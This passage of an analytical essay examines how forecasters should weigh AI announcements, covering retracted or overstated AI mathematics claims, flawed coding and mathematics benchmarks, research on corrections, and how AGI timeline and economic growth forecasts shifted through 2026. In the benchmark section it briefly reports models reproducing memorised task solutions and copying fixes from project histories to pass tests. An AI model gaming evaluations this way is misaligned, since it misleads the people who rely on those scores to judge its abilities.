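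Some proofs fail, and AI reviewers don't always notice. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also recounts an attempt to prove a conjecture that the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer proposed in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex, the company's programming assistant, reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the argument, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. The three reviews were weaker evidence than they seemed, probably because related models tend to miss the same errors.

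### A sound result, wrongly described

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main archive of those problems, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions that others had already published. He had marked the problems as open because he did not know of a solution. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and that the OpenAI executive who had made the claim deleted his post.

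The solutions were correct. OpenAI had good evidence that its model could search a scattered literature better than a specialist who had spent years on these problems, but no evidence of original discovery. That search skill may well be worth more to most businesses than a new theorem. A forecaster who had raised her forecast because of the announcement should have revised it to reflect skill at search instead of discovery, but not necessarily all the way back to its original level.

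A milder case followed in August 2026, when OpenAI released ten mathematical results from GPT-6 Astra, then still in development. The company said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Howlett reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting results drew on recent work without properly citing it. One improved the known limit on how tightly balls can fit together in spaces with very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said its central argument came from a 2016 paper he had co-written, and accused OpenAI of research misconduct. The other concerned groups, a basic structure in algebra, and combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of both papers, called the new step "creative and at the same time elementary".

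OpenAI reworded its announcement, and the objections that Howlett reported concerned credit and novelty rather than whether the theorems were true. The objections still affect the likelihood ratio, because a less capable system might manage a short step from recent papers, but only a very capable one could break a ten-year deadlock unaided. The corrected description is therefore less surprising than the original if AI's abilities are modest, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

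### Faulty tests

Corrections to benchmarks are different because the error is in the test itself. They have also raised AI's apparent abilities about as often as they have lowered them.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. A model has to fix a bug, and its code must pass tests that the model cannot see. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, which looked like a slowdown. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had often failed. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the task had not mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working code.

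About 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, were faulty. A perfect programmer who failed all of them would score about 84%. Models at 81% were therefore close to the highest score they could get without guessing what the tests required, so the slowdown was poor evidence that AI programming had stopped improving.

OpenAI also found that memorization had raised scores. The tasks and their solutions were public, and every leading model the researchers tested, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the researchers had judged almost impossible, and on one of these its written reasoning included a memorized detail from the software's release notes. Because faulty tests had also lowered scores, nobody can say for certain which effect was larger for a given model.

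OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer test, Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that it did so because about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories (The Decoder, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*).

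FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly secret mathematics problems, had even more faults. The research organisation Epoch AI runs it with funding from OpenAI. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI disclosed in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

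Errors in a benchmark's answer key mostly lower the scores of strong models. A model that solves the affected problem is marked wrong, while one that fails it gains nothing unless it makes the same mistake as the examiner. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 a fix to the grading of one problem showed that five versions of OpenAI's models had answered it correctly. In June Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest group, so scores on the original version may have seriously understated what the best models could do. As models approach full marks, errors in the answer key are likely to cause a growing share of their apparent failures.

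Scores can also change when the test stays the same. OpenAI published its page announcing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, took it down, and put it up again later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini compared archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The table shows some of the changes, including changes to the hallucination rate, which is how often a model makes things up.

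| Model and measure | 3 September, 2:23 pm | 3 September, about 5:20 pm | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older OpenAI model), hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, hardest FrontierMath problems | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hardest FrontierMath problems | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

Astra's FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable doubled within three hours, from about 10 points to about 20, and then shrank to 15. These swings reflect a difference of at most four problems. Fable's three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers on a set of 41 of the hardest problems, which Epoch AI keeps secret. OpenAI told Forlini that most such scores vary by a few percentage points from run to run, and that it had changed the figures to give its best estimates. Some of the changes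 favoured its rival Anthropic, two of whose models gained between one and two points on a medical test.

The choice of set-up affected the results much more than any of these edits did. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9% with a powerful set of software tools and 63% with the standard set, according to the independent foundation that created the test. Both scores are correct, but if a reader compares one model's 99.9% with another model's standard score, part of the apparent advance will come from the difference in tools.

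### Discounting an announcement in advance

A forecaster can allow for false announcements before anyone corrects them. In the running example, she expects a proof within the year with probability 0.9 if fast growth is coming and 0.7 if it isn't. Suppose the company falsely announces a proof half the time when it fails to find one. The chance of an announcement is then 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95 if fast growth is coming, and 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.29 to 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so an announcement raises her forecast of fast growth from 10% to 11.0% instead of 12.5%.

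More generally, if the company falsely announces a share f of the milestones it misses, the likelihood ratio is (0.9 + 0.1f)/(0.7 + 0.3f).

| Share of missed milestones falsely announced | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an announcement is true | Growth forecast after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 100% | 12.5% |
| One in ten | 1.25 | 96% | 12.2% |
| One in four | 1.19 | 91% | 11.7% |
| Half | 1.12 | 84% | 11.0% |
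| All | 1 | 72% | 10% |

If the company falsely announces half of its misses as successes, the forecaster gives up more than half of the rise in her forecast, even though 84% of announcements are still true. The false announcements have such a large effect because they are more common in the world without fast growth, where the company has more failures to cover up.

The forecaster's 11.0% is a weighted average of two possible forecasts. If experts confirm the proof, she should go up to 12.5%. If they reject it and the year has ended without another proof, she knows the company failed and should drop to 3.6%. A rejection early in the year should only take her back towards 10%, because the company still has time to succeed.

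The discount should depend on how easily others can check the claim. A result checked in Lean needs almost no discount, but a single researcher's study of confidential company data needs a much larger one, however good the researcher's university. If 0.4% of announcements are false, as the October withdrawals would suggest, her forecast after an announcement falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even if 4% are false, her forecast is still 12.1%.

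She might also suspect that companies exaggerate more when their progress is disappointing. If the company made false announcements only in the world without fast growth, and for half of its misses there, the ratio would be 0.9/0.85 and her forecast would rise only to 10.5%.

### Retractions and the trend

A retraction can be strong evidence about a particular result but weak evidence about where AI is heading. Seven months after the embarrassment over the Erdős problems, an OpenAI model made an original discovery about one of them. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026, according to TensorFeed, that its model had disproved the conjecture using ideas from a distant branch of number theory. Bloom, who had corrected the earlier claim,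 co-authored the paper that verified this one, as Mentat points out.

By May 2026, AI could do more than look up other people's mathematics, contrary to what a reader might have concluded from the October 2025 correction. That correction showed that one model had not made ten discoveries and that OpenAI had not checked its claim with Bloom. It did not directly measure how fast the models were improving.

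To apply Bayes' rule to an embarrassing retraction, a forecaster has to estimate how likely it was if fast growth lies ahead and how likely it was otherwise. Rapid progress produces many announcements, some of which will be wrong, while slow progress produces fewer, though a larger share may be exaggerated. If she puts the chance of at least one prominent retraction in a year at 80% with fast growth ahead and 85% without it, seeing one should lower her forecast of fast growth from 10% to about 9.5%. A change in the share of announcements that fail would be better evidence than the number of retractions, which will tend to rise as laboratories publish more.

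AI has also begun to correct human research. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge's AI-found proof showed the existence of a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. Mathematicians now think the paper is wrong. They were probably slow to find the object partly because they had believed the paper.

### Whether people drop a withdrawn belief

These calculations assume that a forecaster can disregard a claim once someone withdraws it. Psychologists have found that people often can't do so completely, which they call the continued influence effect. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a storage closet, and a later one stated that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still blamed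 the paint and gas when explaining features of the fire. They did so less if the correction came with another cause, such as evidence of arson.

Estimates of how much a false claim still influences people after it is corrected differ widely. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a slight remaining influence on average, with a correlation of 0.05. *Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants and found much more remaining influence, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations, although corrections also had a large effect. Given this disagreement, it seems safe to say only that corrections partly work, and that how well they work depends on the circumstances.

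The circumstances were mostly unfavourable for correcting the Toner-Rodgers paper's claims. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections are less effective when the false claim came from a credible source, people had heard it repeatedly, and time had passed before the correction. The paper came from a leading university, major newspapers repeated its claims, and about six months passed before they were corrected. MIT also could not explain what had really happened at the company, if anything had, so readers had no other account to replace the first. But corrections work better when they come from the original source, and MIT was close to being that.

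Scientists also cite retracted papers without acknowledging the retraction. *Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012) estimated that retraction reduces a biomedical paper's yearly citations by 65%. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) found that only 5.4% of 13,252 passages in which biomedical authors cited a paper after its retraction acknowledged the retraction. If both figures applied to a paper that would otherwise have received 100 further citations, about 35 would still appear, and about 33 of those would not acknowledge the retraction.

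Readers can overreact to a retraction, too. *Retractions* (Azoulay and colleagues, 2015) tracks citations to papers on the same subjects as more than 1,100 retracted ones. These related papers lost 5% to 10% of their citations even though they had not been retracted themselves, and they lost more when the retraction involved misconduct than when it followed an honest mistake. Careful studies of AI in laboratories could likewise lose citations because they resemble the Toner-Rodgers paper.

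None of this research concerns AI news, and nobody seems to have measured how far forecasts of AI or growth recover after a correction. The biomedical figures may not apply to preprints, which no journal can retract. Forecasters can partly protect themselves by writing down the likelihood ratio they gave to each announcement. If the evidence later proves worthless, they can remove its effect by dividing their current odds by that ratio, even after other news has moved the forecast.

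## How the beliefs of forecasters and economists have moved

Since 2023, many AI forecasters have moved their estimates of when AI will reach a given ability by several years, though not always in the same direction. Surveys on how fast the economy will grow are rarer, and most of the answers remain close to the growth rates of recent years.

### When AI will reach a given ability

Forecasters usually summarize a timeline by its median, the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares the medians of fifteen forecasters at different times. They include Hassabis, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, several independent researchers and the Metaculus community. Between 2023 and early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier, while Amodei,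 Metaculus and several others moved theirs later. Everyone who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

The comparison uses one definition of AGI, under which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch admits that this definition fits some of the forecasters only loosely. A forecaster who changed definitions between two forecasts could therefore seem to have changed his mind. FutureSearch also rounds the forecast dates to four points in time.

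These forecasters also influence one another, so fifteen revisions in the same direction are much weaker evidence than fifteen independent ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small research group, attributes one of his 2024 revisions partly to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo attributes one of his 2025 revisions mainly to an argument that Lifland helped develop. Both explanations appear in the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists the two men's forecasts by year. By AGI they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

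| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Most of Lifland's shift in 2025 seems to have come from finding problems in his own reasoning rather than from news. He moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July because of corrections to the group's forecasting model and because of "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. He moved it to 2035 in November because a new version of the model gave later dates. Kokotajlo was responding more to events, since he thought that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*, the scenario that the group had published in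 April 2025.

Several newspapers reported these changes as a retreat from a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. The AI Futures Project replies that 2027 had been the single most likely year, not the median, and that reporters had compared it with a new median. If a forecaster thinks AGI could come soon but might also take many decades, the most likely year will be well before the median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Kokotajlo's median did move later by about two and a half years, but the headlines made the change look larger.

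In April 2026 both men reversed direction. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their median forecasts for AGI about a year and a half earlier. It relied mostly on METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, from three years of work to one.

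A rough calculation shows how much each change matters. In April, models could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. At 2,000 working hours to a year, a three-year horizon is 12 doublings away, so cutting 1.5 months from each doubling brings it 18 months closer. Lowering the requirement to one year removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. (The group's full model is more complicated, and its dates moved by less.) The faster doubling time reflected newly released models, but also METR's new version of its measure and a reexamination of old data. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. He explains his revisions carefully, but even he can't fully separate the news from his interpretation of it.

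By August the group had added two other methods, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals:

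months to target = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20, at which AI could replace the programmers. On those estimates, reaching the target would take 5 × log₂ 19 months, or about 21 months, which puts the date in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.6 months, which the group derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would move the date up to November 2027. The three methods gave similar dates, and the group moved its forecasts only slightly earlier.

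The forecasts changed much more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. That is roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

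Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate from METR, rather than the autumn's theorems, as the main reason for their revision. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in the most aggressive version of their model. A result this unlikely under the model is good reason to doubt the model and make a large revision.

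The observation is uncertain, though. METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at 1.3 times, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2, which is far less surprising. The group could not say with confidence why its model had been wrong. Its other extrapolations mostly give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because several of them depend on Anthropic's own figures for how much AI helps its staff.

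Since August, the group's forecasts have also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In September, Amodei (2026) argued for such a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. A forecast of what will happen would have to allow for a deliberate slowdown, and so would give later dates.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo expected AGI in about 2030, and a year later he thought it might well come before 2028. That swing is large but not necessarily irrational, because his group has stressed throughout that it is highly uncertain about the date. A simpler warning sign is a predictable revision, since a forecaster who knows which way he will revise should have done so already. The FutureSearch comparison ends with its writer remarking that he feels he knows the direction of his next revision.

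### A larger panel

The AI Futures Project has a handful of members, and people who join such a group are likely to expect AGI soon. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, is a better guide to wider opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the paper that introduced it, describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

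These experts expect AGI much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the eighth wave of the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the professionals. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

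The median date of 2050 applies only to the 80% of futures in which AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. That chance would reach 50% in about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters' median was slightly earlier, at 2047, also assuming that AGI arrives this century.

The panel's opinion of AI's importance has risen slightly. In the summer of 2025 and again in this wave, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer and 15% raised it by more than a point. Although the experts'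 and superforecasters' averages rose, 11% of participants lowered their answer by more than a point.

### Milestones that came early

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, sooner than most forecasters had expected. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance.

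Within weeks, in LEAP's second wave (18 August to 15 September 2025), the institute asked another question about mathematics: how likely was AI to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem? LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists and 60 economists, put the chance at 60% by 2040. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs followed in September and November 2026.

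The experts were right that it would probably happen, but they seem to have misjudged the speed. A 60% chance over fifteen years works out to about 6% in any one year if each year is equally promising, yet AI solved the first of these problems within a year of the survey and a second soon afterwards.

The same event can look like a surprise or not register at all, depending on how a forecasting question is worded. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires that an AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. In mid-2026 the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030, though only 17 people had taken part. The autumn's proofs may not yet meet these requirements, so a reader who saw only that the question was unresolved could wrongly conclude that AI had not solved any Millennium Problem.

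The panel also underestimated the growth of METR's time horizon. In late April and early May 2026, the median expert expected the best model at the end of the year to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters expected this by 2028. If the horizon doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated, it would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in under six months.

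Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI examined forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. They predicted that the best model would score 40% on FrontierMath, and it scored 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified they predicted 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks are faulty and doubts that this explains the shortfall, but OpenAI's audit found that about 16% were faulty. On a test of computer-security skills, the forecasters expected 62% and the result was 82%. They were AI enthusiasts, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. On this evidence, people who follow AI closely and extrapolate existing trends can forecast benchmark scores a year ahead fairly well.

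### How fast economists expect the economy to grow

The fullest evidence on growth comes from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked the same people about AI's progress and the economy, including how the economy would fare under different assumptions about AI. The answers can show whether someone who expects slow growth doubts the technology or its economic effect.

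Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The questions took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour. The researchers approached 4,866 experts, and about 3% finished. The economists who finished were younger, less experienced and more often European than those who did not, so the researchers reweighted the answers by experience and region, which made little difference to the results. They also tried to include very prominent economists, such as Nobel laureates, but only two from that group remained in the final sample.

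Participants considered three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the "slow" one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells. In the "rapid" one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, AI systems working as researchers do years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could match the cost and reliability of people today, but the ability did not have to be in wide use.

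On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. Most participants therefore expected substantial advances, and the groups differed little, but their growth forecasts were modest. The table shows the median forecasts of yearly growth in US real GDP, first overall and then assuming rapid progress.

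| Group | 2025–29, everything considered | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49, everything considered | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' growth forecast of 2.5% is barely above the 2.4% average of 2021 to 2025, but it is higher than most official and private forecasts. Karger and colleagues found nine other forecasts for 2025 to 2029. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%. The two available forecasts for the late 2040s were 1.3% and 1.6%. Official forecasters expect growth to slow as the population ages, so a forecast of 2.5% in the 2040s implies a sizeable boost, probably from AI. The economists also expected TFP to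 grow by 1.5% a year in the late 2040s, up from about 1% now. Economists often credit the computer boom of the late 1990s with a gain of about that size.

Even under rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, far below double digits. The researchers calculated that this would still make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% would. The economists' typical 80% range was wide, from 1.0% to 7.0%, so they were much less sure about growth in a world with very capable AI than in the world they expected.

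GDP growth of 3.5% slightly understates the technological change the economists had in mind. In the same scenario, they expected the share of adults who have or want a job to drop from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. By itself, that drop would lower GDP growth by about half a percentage point a year, so output per worker would rise faster than the GDP forecast alone suggests.

These figures also suggest that news about AI's abilities would change a typical economist's growth forecast only slightly. If the rapid scenario has a 14% chance and brings 3.5% growth, an overall forecast of 2.5% implies about 2.3% growth otherwise, though this calculation is approximate because it treats medians as averages. If the results of autumn 2026 convinced the economist that rapid progress had a 50% chance, her growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise from 2.5% to 2.9%. If she became certain of rapid progress,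 it would rise to 3.5%.

Karger and colleagues tested this more formally by splitting the disagreement between experts into two parts: differences in the probabilities they give the three scenarios, and differences in the growth they expect within the same scenario. For long-run outcomes, the second part was larger. Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in an earlier paper, that people mostly agree about the economics and disagree about the technology. On the new evidence, even if experts agreed completely on what AI will do and when, most of their disagreement about growth would remain.

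*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) summarises the written reasons economists gave for their forecasts. They most often mentioned that electricity, cars and computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all these obstacles.

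Participants judged which of three scenarios a panel of experts would find closest to the truth in 2030, so the 14% is not the chance that everything in the rapid scenario will come true. The Forecasting Research Institute had used a similar question in LEAP. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected its report after critics objected that it had presented such answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that the slow scenario was also optimistic, for instance about household robots. Someone who expected even less progress still had to choose "slow". Economists might have put less probability on moderate or rapid progress if there had been a fourth, more pessimistic option.

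In June and July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked LEAP about long-run growth, this time in all advanced economies. According to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected growth of 5% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. In that case, the median expert also gave growth a one-in-ten chance of reaching 10% or more. Someone who gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance would therefore see only a 2.5% chance of both rapid progress and double-digit growth. For emerging and developing economies the median was close to 6%, about the same as in the 2000s, partly because some respondents thought robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

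The 5% is higher than the 3.5% that economists had forecast for the United States a few months earlier, but this doesn't show that opinion had moved, because the question covered different countries and economists made up only part of the panel. The AI experts in the earlier survey had already forecast 5.3%.

### Growth forecasts since September 2026

Nobody appears to have published a survey of long-run growth forecasts conducted since the autumn's results. Karger and colleagues finished their survey in February, and the LEAP wave with the growth question closed on 7 July, two months before the Navier–Stokes announcement.

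The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters every quarter. It asks for average growth in GDP and productivity over the next ten years only in the first-quarter survey, so the next answers are due in early 2027. *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (Chinn, 2026) reports that the November panel expected continued growth and saw little risk of a decline. Those forecasts cover the coming quarters, when spending on data centres matters much more than anything a new proof might lead to.

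In 2025 the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked a panel of leading American economists whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next decade. Most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. The centre's latest poll of macroeconomists, with the *Financial Times*, also concerns the near future. Respondents expected growth to continue, and most often named a collapse in AI spending as the likely cause of the next recession, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). Economists can hold that view whether or not they think AI will transform the economy by 2050, because an investment boom can end badly even when the technology is sound, as with railways.

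The autumn may have changed economists' views of long-run growth, but no figures show it, and a change would be hard to detect. By the calculation above, an economist who came to see a 50% chance of rapid progress would raise her forecast by 0.4 percentage points. With 69 economists, whose answers vary widely, an average shift of that size could easily arise by chance. If the ten-year forecasts hardly move in early 2027, that will not prove that forecasters ignored the news.

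### Why the two beliefs are so far apart

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, AI experts gave a 62% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, about the same as the economists, and both groups' median growth forecast for 2025 to 2029 was 2.5%. Forecasts varied much more within each group than between the two. The groups differ clearly only in their forecasts for the late 2040s, and mainly if AI progress is rapid. The survey therefore only partly supports the idea that AI insiders expect explosive growth and economists do not. The typical AI expert seems to have high hopes for the technology but an ordinary growth forecast for this decade. The sample may not represent the laboratories well, though, because it included only 27 people from AI companies, all willing to spend a working day on a survey.

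One explanation is that economists, and the AI experts who agree with them, have good reason to give AI capabilities less weight when forecasting growth. They can point to earlier technologies and to AI's small effect on productivity so far. The record of AI forecasters also supports this view. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical predictions in a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 mostly came true, including chatbots that reason in writing and work as agents, but that most of its predictions about politics and culture did not. Growth depends on politics, regulation and business habits as well as technology, so a good record on benchmarks is only a modest reason to trust someone's growth forecast. A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI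 to a battery that charges faster than it can discharge, using the example of self-driving cars, which companies have to introduce city by city under different rules.

Another possibility is that economists adjust too slowly. The forecasts for the Olympiad gold, the Millennium problems and the time horizon were too cautious, and economists were among the LEAP experts who made some of them. But those forecasts were about AI's capabilities, and correcting them would raise a typical economist's growth forecast only a little. It would be more serious if economists underestimated how much highly capable AI would affect the economy, but nobody can check that until such AI exists.

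The 421 enthusiasts whom Epoch AI studied expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. This was partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, but revenue also grew nearly fivefold in a year, which almost nobody had expected. If even people who expected AGI within years were too cautious about how fast customers would pay for AI, economists may well have been too. But the increase of about $24 billion is less than 0.1% of US GDP. Revenue can grow at this rate for some time before it visibly affects economic growth figures, so the forecasts of economic growth may still be right.

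Moll and Imas favour a third explanation, that people in AI extrapolate from their own surroundings. Programmers at AI companies have the best tools, know how to use them and do work that suits the tools. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported on average that AI made them four times as productive at coding. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its result too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Lifland and colleagues report both figures, and Kokotajlo settled on a speed-up of 2 times. An employee who took the company's figure as typical of all office work would expect enormous growth.

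Early-career mathematicians also changed their expectations in 2026. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released the largest batch of results on 6 October.

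These people had good reason to revise their expectations. Proving theorems is a large part of a young mathematician's job, so an AI that can prove them is already close to doing useful work. The survey may have attracted people who were already worried, but the share is high enough that many would probably have given the same answer anyway. However, the respondents were not forecasting GDP, and academic mathematics employs a tiny fraction of the workforce. Anyone who assumes that nurses, builders and shop managers are about to go through what mathematicians went through that summer is making the mistake that Moll and Imas warn against.

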